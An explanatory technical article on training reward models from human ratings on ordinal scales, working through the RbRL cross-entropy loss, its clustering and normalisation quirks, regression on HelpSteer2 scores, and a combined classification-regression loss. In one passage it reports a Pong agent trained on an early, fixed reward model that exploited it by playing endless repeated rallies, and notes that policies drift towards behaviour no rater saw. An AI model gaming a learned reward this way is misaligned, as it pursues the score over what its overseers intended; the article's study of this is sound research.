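# Learning Reward Models from Human Ratings on Ordinal Scales

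## What rating feedback is and how it trains an agent

Rating-based reward learning trains an artificial agent from human judgements of single examples. A person watches one piece of behaviour, or reads one answer from a language model, and puts it in one of a few ordered classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A learning algorithm then fits a function that gives behaviour numerical scores that agree with those labels, and a second algorithm trains the agent to get high scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

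Rating feedback is useful for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula to score it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The score would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how.

Suppose a person wants a simulated robot to run to the right as fast as it can. At first it thrashes about in place. A program shows her a clip one or two seconds long, and she labels it "bad". In the next clip the robot shuffles forward a little, and she labels it "neutral". After hundreds of labels, the robot runs, and she labels most clips "good". In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had volunteers rate clips of this running task, but with only two classes. Much of the vocabulary below comes from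 their method, RbRL.

### From labels to behaviour

Such a task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (for the robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), a set of actions (the forces it applies), probabilities for how each action changes the state, a reward function that assigns a number to every state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. White and colleagues remove the reward function and add n rating classes, numbered from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best. With three classes, "bad" is 0, "neutral" is 1 and "good" is 2.

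A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, and the rater sees it as a clip. White and colleagues used segments of 50 steps. A trajectory is a longer run or a complete one. The policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The reward model, written r̂, is a learned function, normally a neural network, that gives a number to each state and action and so stands in for the missing reward. Adding up its outputs over a segment σ of k steps, with discounting, gives the predicted return:

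R̂(σ) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + γ r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r̂(sₖ, aₖ)

If the reward model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 over three steps and γ is 0.9, the predicted return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.893. The rater never sees this number and gives one label to the whole clip, so the fitting procedure has to work out which steps account for that label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that longer clips give the rater more context, while judgements of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to provide. The calculation is simpler for a language model if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, because the predicted return is then the single number the reward model gives the answer.

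Training goes round a loop of four steps.

1. The current policy, which is random at the start, acts in the environment, and the program stores the segments.
2. The program picks some segments and shows them one at a time to a rater, who assigns each to a class.
3. A supervised-learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predicted returns agree with the labels.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the discounted sum of the reward model's outputs, and the loop begins again.

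*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same four steps for raters who compare clips in pairs. Changing the kind of feedback changes only the second and third steps. Most of the difficulty is in defining "agree" in the third step, because a label is a word and a predicted return is a number, and someone has to decide when the two match.

A reward model is used instead of having a person give every reward mainly because deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch. The reward model generalises from the clips that people saw to the ones they did not, which allowed Christiano and colleagues to train agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. However, the fourth step trains the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that no rater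 ever saw.

### When the ratings arrive, and who gives them

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, distinguish two ways of collecting feedback. In the offline setting, researchers fit the reward model once to a fixed set of ratings and then use it to train the policy. In the online setting, people continue to give ratings while the agent learns, and the reward model keeps changing. White and colleagues used the online setting. Each of their participants gave ratings for 30 minutes while the reward model and the policy were both learning, and training then continued without the person up to four million time steps. Kharyal and colleagues ran their own user study offline, with 100 ratings per person on each task.

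Christiano and colleagues tested offline feedback by fitting the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They think this happens because the policy moves on to situations that the early clips did not cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. This explanation does not depend on the feedback being comparisons, so it should hold for ratings too.

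How much it matters depends on where the fixed set comes from. For their offline experiments with simulated ratings, Kharyal and colleagues trained an agent on the benchmark's own reward, stored its trajectories during training, and drew equal numbers from every class. The resulting set contains both good and bad behaviour. Using a fixed set is a sensible way to compare two training losses because it removes choices such as how often to ask for a rating, but building one this way requires already having a working reward function.

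With a reward function, researchers can also replace human raters with a simulated teacher, a program that computes the true return of a segment and reports which bin it falls into. If true returns run from 0 to 90, with boundaries at 30 and 60, then a segment that earns 59 is labeled "neutral" and one that earns 61 is labeled "good". White and colleagues divided the largest possible range of reward for a segment into equal bins. The learner receives only the labels, and the researchers then score the finished policy on the true reward.

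Simulated ratings are inexpensive and repeatable, but they somewhat favor the methods under test because they follow the true return exactly and don't vary with fatigue or changing standards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes simulated teachers with a range of human-like irrationalities because a perfect teacher is unrealistic. With real raters, Kharyal and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. They also cite a review of preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tried fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone other than the authors. Success with a simulated teacher therefore shows that a method can recover a reward from clean labels, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method performs with a person's labels.

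### Comparisons, and the case for ratings

The established alternative is to show the rater two clips and ask which is better. Researchers usually turn such answers into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A)))

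With predicted returns of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that the person chooses A is 0.73. A gap of 4 raises it to 0.98, and equal returns give 0.5. The algorithm fits the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. When the model gives A a probability of 0.73, that loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a less expected choice changes the reward model more.

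The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the reward's absolute level, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

White and colleagues begin their argument for ratings with the limits of comparisons. A rater who can only compare two clips, A and B, cannot report that A is better but both are bad, or how much better A is. Her choice carries at most one bit of information, while a rating can carry up to 1.58 bits with three classes and 2.32 with five. A rater reaches these maximums only if she uses all the classes equally often. Early in training, when perhaps 90% of clips are bad and the rest divide evenly between the two other classes, a three-class rating carries about 0.57 bits, less than a well-chosen comparison.

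Christiano and colleagues, however, chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. One reason, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is that each clip in a comparison serves as a reference point for the other, whereas a person judging a single clip has to keep the standard in mind.

### Where the idea came from

People were rating agents' behaviour before the deep-learning version of either approach existed. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). In TAMER, a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. The agent learns to predict those signals and picks the action with the highest prediction. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the trainer's signal as −1, 0 or +1,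 in effect a three-class rating of a single action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. If they were right, a "good" given in the fifth minute does not mean the same as one given in the twenty-fifth. COACH, a method from 2017, builds on the related finding that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that COACH treats the feedback as an advantage rather than a reward, meaning that it measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does.

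Learning from comparisons developed separately. Two research groups introduced it independently in 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep networks, Atari games and simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. White and colleagues used ratings in the same kind of loop, with cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting examples into classes. In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues replaced that loss with one that accounts for the order of the classes, and named their method R4.

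### What "good" above "neutral" asserts

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946 that data come on different types of scale. On a nominal scale the labels are only names, like blood groups. An ordinal scale adds an order, and an interval scale adds known distances, as with degrees Celsius. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens distinguished the types by which renumberings preserve the information. Any one-to-one renumbering works for a nominal scale, but an ordinal scale requires one that keeps the order, so the codes 0, 1, 2 for "bad", "neutral" and "good" could just as well be 0, 1, 10. An interval scale allows only changes of unit and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Statisticians have argued over this typology from the beginning, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object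 to using it to guide the design of statistical software. Even if one accepts their objection, the typology can still be useful for describing what information a label leaves out.

Suppose a rater labels 30 clips "bad", "neutral" or "good", with ten in each class. If she is consistent, every "good" clip has a higher return, by her own unstated standard, than every "neutral" one, and every "neutral" clip has a higher return than every "bad" one. Her ratings therefore give the order of 300 pairs of clips. They don't give the order of the other 135 pairs, in which both clips are in the same class, or show whether "neutral" is halfway between "bad" and "good" or very close to one of them.

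The distances between ratings hardly mattered for TAMER because, as Knox and Stone point out, choosing the top action gives the same policy whenever the learned function ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would. The distances do matter when a policy is trained to maximise an expected sum of rewards. For example, one policy might always produce a neutral clip, while a second produces a good clip half the time and a bad one the other half. Different returns for bad, neutral and good clips can fit the same labels perfectly but change which policy is better. With returns of 0, 1 and 2, the two policies tie. With 0, 1 and 10, the second policy has the higher expected return, 5 against 1. With 0, 9 and 10, the first does, 9 against 5.

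The reward model must therefore determine distances between classes that the rater never gave. Some follow indirectly from the labels, because a single reward function must fit many clips that share the same movements. For example, if a clip with two strides is rated above a clip with one leap, then a leap is worth less than two strides, ignoring discounting. The remaining distances depend on the network and its training objective, so it matters what each objective assumes about them.

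## The rating-based cross-entropy loss

White and colleagues match labels to returns by dividing the range of predicted returns into intervals, one for each label. They calculate the probability of each label from where a segment's predicted return falls in that range. Cross-entropy then compares those probabilities with the rater's label. The arithmetic takes only a few lines and can be followed with a batch of six segments.

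### From predicted returns to a loss

Suppose a rater has called two clips "bad", three "neutral" and one "good", and the current reward model predicts returns of −3, −2, 0, 3, 5 and 7 for the six clips.

RbRL first rescales the returns so that they run from 0 to 1:

R(σ) = (R̂(σ) − lowest R̂) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

The lowest return is −3 and the range is 10, so the normalised returns are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Adding 100 to all six predicted returns, or doubling them, would give the same normalised returns. The loss therefore cannot determine the level or the scale of the reward, whereas the Bradley-Terry model leaves only the level undetermined.

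The next step places the class boundaries, B₀ to Bₙ. The outer two are always 0 and 1. The others are set so that each interval holds as many clips as the rater put in that class. She used "bad" twice, so B₁ lies halfway between the second and third lowest returns, at 0.2. B₂ lies halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.9. This rule uses only the counts, so it doesn't check whether the two lowest clips are the ones she called "bad". White and colleagues chose it because people differ in how often they use each label.

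The probability of each label then depends on where R falls among the boundaries:

Qᵢ = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

Here k is a positive constant that the experimenter sets. If R lies inside the interval of class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. The exponent is zero or negative for every other class, so the class whose interval contains R is always the most probable. With k = 10, the exponents for the clip at R = 0.6 are −2.4, 1.2 and −1.2. Their exponentials are 0.09, 3.32 and 0.30, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.02 for "bad", 0.89 for "neutral" and 0.08 for "good".

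The loss for a clip is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's label, and the total loss is the sum over all clips. For the clip at 0.6, the loss is 0.11 if the rater called it "neutral", 2.51 if she called it "good" and 3.71 if she called it "bad".

This last step moves clips into the right intervals. If the rater had called the clip at 0.1 "neutral" and the clip at 0.3 "bad", the counts and the boundaries would be the same, but the loss on each of the two clips would be about 1.2 instead of 0.3. Training would then push them past each other.

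### A simpler form of the same model

Multiplying out the brackets makes the formula much easier to read. The simplification, and the consequences drawn from it below, follow from White and colleagues' formula but are not results that they report. For each class,

(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) = R² − (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)R + BᵢBᵢ₊₁

The R² term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. For two neighbouring classes, what remains is

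log(Qᵢ₊₁ / Qᵢ) = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)

The log-odds of the higher label over the lower one increase linearly with R and are zero at the boundary between the two. For "neutral" over "bad" at R = 0.6, the log-odds are 10 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 3.6, or odds of about 37 to 1, which matches the ratio of the probabilities 0.89 and 0.02 before rounding.

Statisticians call this an adjacent-category logit model. One version, the partial credit model, is common in educational testing. In *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019), it is written so that the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers are a person's trait minus a threshold. RbRL has the same form when all its intervals are equally wide, with the predicted return, multiplied by 2k/n, in place of the trait. In general, the slope of the log-odds is k times the combined width of the two intervals, so unequal widths give different slopes.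 In the example, the slope is 9 between "bad" and "neutral" and 8 between "neutral" and "good". RbRL is therefore a case of the stereotype model with fixed scores, which *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) attributes to Anderson (1984). In that model, each class has a score that determines how strongly the predictor affects it, and in RbRL this score is the midpoint of the interval.

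Unconstrained, unequal slopes can make a model lose the order of the classes. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) points out that an adjacent-category model with separate coefficients for every pair of neighbours is equivalent to multinomial regression, the usual model for classes with no order. RbRL uses the same number, R, for every pair. Each slope is positive, so each label becomes more likely relative to the one below it as R rises, unless both classes have zero width.

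With only two classes, the formula reduces to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B₁)))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the clip is preferred to a reference clip with return B₁, with the difference in returns multiplied by k. A two-class rating thus works like a comparison with an imaginary clip whose return equals the boundary.

### What k controls

White and colleagues describe k as a parameter for label noise. In the simplified formula, it sets how sharply the probabilities change from one label to the next. At k = 0, all labels are equally probable for every clip. At a very large k, one label has a probability near 1 except close to a boundary. With five equally wide classes, a clip at the centre of the middle interval gets that interval's label with probability 0.22 at k = 1, 0.36 at k = 10, 0.62 at k = 30 and 0.96 at k = 100.

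Researchers have used quite different values of k. White and colleagues drew their illustration of the model with k = 30, and *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) used the same value in experiments. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) left k out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. At that value, the model can hardly ever give any label a high probability. Even a clip at R = 1 gets the highest of five labels with a probability of only 0.26.

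If k stays at 30, adding classes lowers the probability of the right label at the centre of a middle interval, from 0.93 with three classes to 0.62 with five and 0.39 with eight. An experimenter who adds classes without raising k therefore also assumes noisier labels, so a comparison of different numbers of classes at the same k mixes the effects of both changes.

### Does the loss ignore the order of the classes?

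Wu and colleagues object that the cross-entropy loss treats the rating classes independently and penalises only misclassification, so it does not reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1.

The objection is correct for an ordinary classifier, which has a separate output for each class. If such a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 went to the neighbouring class or to the opposite end of the scale. *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) makes the same point about predicting the number of fires: when the true class is 4, predicting class 0 is penalised as much as predicting class 3. *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (2026) describes cross-entropy as treating ordered classes as nominal, like blood groups.

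RbRL uses the same loss but calculates all the class probabilities from one number, the clip's return R, so the right label gets a low probability if R is far from the interval for that class. The table shows this for a clip that the rater put in class 3, the second best of five, with equally wide intervals and k = 30. The last column is the derivative of the loss with respect to R. A negative value means that training raises R.

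| R | Interval that contains R | Probability of class 3 | Loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | class 0 | 0.00002 | 11.1 | −33 |
| 0.3 | class 1 | 0.005 | 5.3 | −24 |
| 0.5 | class 2 | 0.19 | 1.7 | −12 |
| 0.7 | class 3 | 0.62 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | class 4 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 9 |

The loss is 1.7 when the prediction is one class too low and 11.1 when it is three classes too low, and the correction is nearly three times as strong in the second case. The same pattern holds for other numbers. With the boundaries fixed, the loss is convex in R, so it has a single lowest point and rises on both sides of it.

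Another way to test the objection is to swap the labels "neutral" and "bad" throughout the data. An ordinary classifier can reach the same loss by exchanging two of its outputs. RbRL would have to learn a different reward, one that ranks the formerly neutral clips lowest, so it does take the order of the labels into account.

The objection is still partly right, because the penalty depends on distance in predicted return and not on how many classes the error crosses. When few clips are "neutral" and their returns lie close together, the "neutral" interval is narrow, so the loss penalizes mistaking a good clip for a bad one only slightly more than mistaking it for a neutral one. Wu and colleagues add a regression term to the loss because they take RbRL to ignore the order of the classes. That term may well be useful for other reasons, but this one does not justify it, since RbRL does take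 order into account.

### Where the loss pulls each class

Write mⱼ for the midpoint of interval j. If the rater chose class i, and if we hold the boundaries and the normalisation fixed, the derivative of the loss is

dL/dR = 2k(Σⱼ Qⱼmⱼ − mᵢ)

The sum is the expected midpoint under the model's own probabilities. Training lowers R when the expected midpoint is above the midpoint of the rater's class, raises R when it is below, and leaves R unchanged only when the two are equal.

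For a class in the middle of the scale, the loss is lowest close to the centre of the class's interval. With five equal classes and k = 30, the loss for a class-3 clip is lowest at R = 0.702, and the interval's midpoint is 0.7.

The top and bottom classes behave differently. The top interval has the highest midpoint, so an average of all the midpoints is always below it. The derivative of the loss is therefore negative at every R, and training pushes "very good" clips all the way to 1. By the same reasoning, it pushes "very bad" clips to 0. White and colleagues, however, write that each class is most probable when R is at the centre of its interval, and they illustrate this with five equal classes and k = 30. With those values, a clip at 0.9, the centre of the top interval, gets the top label with probability 0.76, while a clip at 1 gets it with probability 0.92. Their argument works for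 the numerator of Qᵢ, which peaks at the midpoint, but the denominator also changes with R. Kharyal and colleagues repeat the claim that the loss concentrates the returns of every class around its midpoint.

Even the middle classes stay near their midpoints only if k is large enough. At k = 1 with five equal classes, the expected midpoint is just 0.57 when R = 1. Because it never reaches 0.7, the midpoint of class 3, the loss pushes class-3 clips to the top of the scale along with class-4 clips. It pushes the class-4 clips harder, which may keep the two classes in order, but the classes no longer settle in their own intervals.

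Unequal widths can have a similar effect. Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so a narrow "neutral" interval lies next to a wide "good" one. At k = 10, the probability of "neutral" is highest at R = 0.18, which is inside the "bad" interval. At k = 30, the peak moves to R = 0.24, close to the midpoint of the "neutral" interval, 0.25.

### Clustering within classes

Suppose the reward model ranks every "good" clip above every "neutral" one, and every "neutral" clip above every "bad" one. RbRL sets its boundaries by counting clips up from the lowest predicted reward, so each boundary falls in the gap between two classes. Every clip then lies in the interval of its own class, its most probable label is the one the rater gave, and the reward is consistent with all the information in the ratings.

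The loss, however, is still above zero and can fall further. If the rater's labels for the six clips in the first example follow the order of the returns, the three neutral clips have returns of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and their combined loss is 0.83 at k = 10. Moving all three returns to their average, 0.57, without changing the boundaries reduces this loss to 0.30. Because the loss is convex, replacing several returns in any class with their average always lowers their total loss, unless they were already equal.

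Recomputing the boundaries doesn't remove the effect. If the six returns change from 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the new boundaries are 0.25 and 0.75, and the total loss falls from 1.70 to 1.23. The only change is that the reward model now gives every clip in a class the same return, which doesn't make any label more correct.

White and colleagues mention a related limitation, that RbRL "does not seek to distinguish between samples from the same rating class". The derivative shows that the loss goes further and pushes the reward model to remove such distinctions. This could matter most in the top class, because if every "good" run earns nearly the same reward, the policy gains little by turning a good run into an excellent one. Kharyal and colleagues base a formal argument against RbRL on this effect.

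The clips may not cluster fully in practice, because the reward model must fit many segments that share the same states and actions, and it usually cannot give them all identical totals. A larger k also weakens the pull on clips that are well inside their interval, because their loss is already almost zero. At k = 30, the total loss is only 0.31 for the original six returns and 0.03 for the clustered ones.

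A similar calculation shows that when the classes are equally common and nothing else in the data settles the distances between them, RbRL leans towards making a neutral clip worth the average of a bad one and a good one. With one clip from each of three classes, the "bad" one at 0 and the "good" one at 1, the total loss at k = 10 is 0.55 if the "neutral" clip is at 0.5. The loss rises to 0.73 if the neutral clip is at 0.3, even though the order is the same. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the classes, but a policy's choice between consistently neutral behaviour and a gamble between good and bad can depend on the distances.

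### The rest of the batch, and empty classes

White and colleagues say they model the rating probabilities without comparing the segment to other segments. The formula for Qᵢ contains the return of only one segment, but the normalisation and the boundaries depend on all the others.

Suppose that the best of the six clips had a predicted return of 17 instead of 7. The normalised returns become 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and the boundaries move to 0.1 and 0.7. The neutral clip with a predicted return of 3 used to lie at 0.6, slightly above the best value for its class, so training pushed it down. It now lies at 0.3, below the best value, so training pushes it up, even though its label and predicted return have not changed.

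This hardly matters with a large fixed set of ratings, because a single clip has little influence unless it is the highest or lowest. It matters more when the program recomputes the normalisation and boundaries for each small training batch, as Luu and colleagues do, because the class proportions then vary by chance from batch to batch, and the boundaries vary with them.

If no clips are rated in a class, White and colleagues set its upper boundary equal to its lower one, giving it an interval of zero width. Such a class can never be the single most probable label, but it still receives some probability. For example, if there are no neutral clips and both inner boundaries lie at 0.5, then at k = 10 a clip at R = 0.4 has a probability of 0.51 of being "bad", 0.31 of being "neutral" and 0.19 of being "good". The loss therefore pushes the bad and good clips further from the boundary than it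 would with only two classes.

The problem is worse when every clip in a batch is rated "bad". The "bad" interval then has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with the other two classes squeezed into the point at 1. The loss pushes every clip towards 0, but the normalisation always assigns 1 to the clip with the highest return. The three labels are equally probable at that point, so the clip's loss is 1.10 however good the reward model is. The labels contain no information about which clip is best, yet the loss keeps changing the reward. Ratings are supposed to let a person say that everything she has seen is bad, but the normalisation handles that case poorly.

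Luu and colleagues ran into the problem when they used ratings from a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text. Most of the early ratings were "bad", so many training batches contained only one class. This disrupted the choice of boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common class for everything.

### The first experiments

White and colleagues first tested the loss in 2024 with simulated teachers on two tasks from the B-Pref benchmark, Walker and Quadruped. In these tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged simulated robot learn to move. The teacher gave 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped, and training lasted four million time steps. The comparison method learned from pairwise preferences, and its teacher always preferred the segment with the higher true return.

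Both methods trained several reward models on the same labels and used the disagreement among them to choose queries. RbRL requested a rating for the segment on which the models' predictions varied most. White and colleagues ran each version ten times and tried several numbers of rating classes.

White and colleagues found that using more classes improved RbRL's results on Walker but worsened them on Quadruped. RbRL beat the preference method with five or six classes on Walker and with two or three on Quadruped. They report no number of classes that won on both tasks, so an experimenter would not know whether more classes would help on a new task.

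They suspect that the decline on Quadruped comes from the simulated teacher's evenly spaced bins. The spacing could matter. If the largest possible return for a segment is 50, a teacher with two classes rates everything below 25 as "bad", while a teacher with five classes separates a return of 8 from one of 12. More bins might help an agent whose early segments fall on both sides of a low boundary, but not one whose segments all earn less than 8. However, the number of classes also changes how much noise RbRL assumes at a given k, which could also explain the decline.

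The experiments were a reasonable first demonstration that an agent can learn these tasks from ratings alone. They are much weaker evidence on whether this loss makes good use of the ratings, because RbRL and the preference method differ in both the feedback and the loss. To separate the effects of the two, an experimenter has to keep the ratings the same and change only the loss.

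## Treating ratings as numbers

The simplest other loss for the same ratings takes the class numbers at face value. With "bad", "neutral" and "good" as 0, 1 and 2, training minimises the squared difference between a clip's predicted return and the number of its rating class c:

L = Σ (R̂(σ) − c(σ))²

This is ordinary least-squares regression. The six clips of the previous section had predicted returns of −3, −2, 0, 3, 5 and 7. If the rater called the first two "bad", the next three "neutral" and the last one "good", the squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 4, 16 and 25, which add up to 59. The returns already put the clips in the right order, but they extend far outside the range from 0 to 2. The best possible shift and rescaling of the six returns would reduce the loss to 0.48. To reach zero loss, the reward model has to give every neutral clip a return of exactly 1.

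Regression therefore fixes the level and scale of the reward, which RbRL does not. This helps when every clip in a batch is "bad". All the targets are then 0 and the returns can approach 0, whereas RbRL's normalisation still assigns 1 to the best of the bad clips. However, regression removes differences within a class more thoroughly. With a large k, RbRL hardly changes the return of a clip that is well inside its interval, but squared error keeps changing the return until it reaches the target.

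If several raters label the same clip differently, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their labels. With "bad", "neutral" and "good" coded as 0, 1 and 2, a clip that half of them call "bad" and half "good" gets a return of 1, the same as a clip that everyone calls "neutral". An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the labels, so "good" could also be coded as 5. The disputed clip would then get a return of 2.5 and count as much better than neutral.

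### Scoring a language model's answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) describe the Bradley-Terry model and regression on several scores per answer as the two main approaches to training reward models for language models. They trained their regression models on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers from NVIDIA.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each score has a written description. For helpfulness, 4 means the answer does everything the prompt asked for, 3 means it is mostly helpful but could be improved, 2 means it misses the user's overall goal in some way, 1 means it is only slightly usable, and 0 means it is useless. The dataset has 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts.

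At least three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped answers whose remaining scores still differed by more than 2. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. Part of that rise comes from removing answers that people disagreed about, so 0.791 overstates how well people agree on a typical answer. For coherence, kappa was only 0.428 after filtering. Weighted kappa also depends on treating ratings as numbers, because its quadratic weights make a disagreement between 0 and 4 count sixteen times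 as much as one between 0 and 1.

The reward model is a language model with an added linear layer. The language model reads the prompt and the answer, and at the end of the answer its last layer outputs a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text. The linear layer multiplies h by a matrix W with five columns to produce five scores, one per attribute. Training adjusts W and the language model together to minimise the mean squared error between these scores and the annotators' ratings. Suppose the ratings are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, in the order the attributes appear above, and the model predicts 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 1.8 and 2.4. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.25, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, and the loss is their mean, 0.22.

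A policy needs one reward, so Wang and colleagues combined three of the scores:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

For the predictions above, this gives 6.635. Before training a policy with reinforcement learning, they subtracted the mean reward of the HelpSteer2 answers from each reward and divided by the standard deviation.

The weights cannot come from the ratings, which contain no information about how many points of coherence are worth one point of correctness. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Their weights therefore come from pairwise choices, even though the scores come from ratings. This also means that RewardBench is not a fully independent test of their models' accuracy (88.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model), although a handful of weights can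 hardly overfit thousands of pairs by much. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for the weights on a separate set of preferences.

A simpler option is to predict helpfulness alone, which makes the weighted sum unnecessary. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that this version scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for a model trained on all five attributes. The gap is small, but it gives no reason to prefer the five-attribute model if one needs only a reward.

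### Combining classification with regression

Wu and colleagues use both losses at once for simulated robots. They argue that a rater picks a category but also judges how far a clip falls from some internal standard, so the reward model should fit the ratings in both ways. The classification part is RbRL's cross-entropy. The regression part compares the predicted return, before normalisation, with a target that they compute from the rating:

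target = log(1 + α × (rating summed over the steps of the segment))

They set α to 0.5. The logarithm compresses high ratings, which they say makes training more stable when most early clips come from a random policy and get low ratings.

The sum in this formula makes the spacing of the classes depend on the length of the clip, although nothing in the ratings justifies this. For a clip of one step, the targets for "bad", "neutral" and "good" are 0, 0.41 and 0.69, so the lower gap is 1.4 times the upper one. For a clip of 50 steps, they are 0, 3.26 and 3.93, and the lower gap is nearly five times the upper one.

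The two losses come in different units, and a fixed mixture would need someone to decide how much squared error is worth how much cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues instead let training set the balance, with a scheme that Kendall, Gal and Cipolla developed for computer vision:

L = L_cls / (2λ_cls²) + log λ_cls + L_reg / (2λ_reg²) + log λ_reg

L_cls is the cross-entropy, L_reg is the squared error, and the two λs are parameters trained along with the reward model. A large λ reduces the weight of its loss, but the logarithm penalises large values, so the model cannot switch a loss off. Wu and colleagues interpret a small λ as high confidence in that part.

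Setting the derivative with respect to each λ to zero shows what the weights do. The total is lowest when λ² equals the loss that it divides, which gives each loss a weight of 1/(2 × loss). If the cross-entropy is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5. Putting these values back into the formula leaves

L = ½ log L_cls + ½ log L_reg + 1

so reducing either loss by a tenth improves the total equally, whatever its units. That is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a mixture by hand. However, a small loss can also come from easy data. If nearly all early clips are "bad", nearly all targets are 0, and a reward model that outputs 0 everywhere has a tiny squared error. The regression part would then get a large weight without having learned to tell good behaviour from bad.

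Wu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. The tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart, which has five state variables and one action variable, to Quadruped, which has 78 state variables and 12 action variables. The researchers tried two to six rating classes on each task, with 2,000 ratings from early in training, four million time steps and ten runs per configuration. They compared the method with RbRL and with an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, on the task's true reward.

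They report that the combined method consistently earned higher average returns than RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat the PPO agent with the true reward on all six tasks. They plot the returns but give no table of values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The comparison with the true reward also favors the new method, which had five chances per task to beat the PPO agent, one for each number of classes.

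Wu and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the losses, and one with both losses at a fixed weight of 0.5. The full method did best in most cases. The exceptions were Cartpole-balance and Walker with two and four classes, where fixed weights or regression alone did slightly better. Fixed weights generally beat either loss alone, which suggests that more of the gain comes from using both losses than from learning how to weight them.

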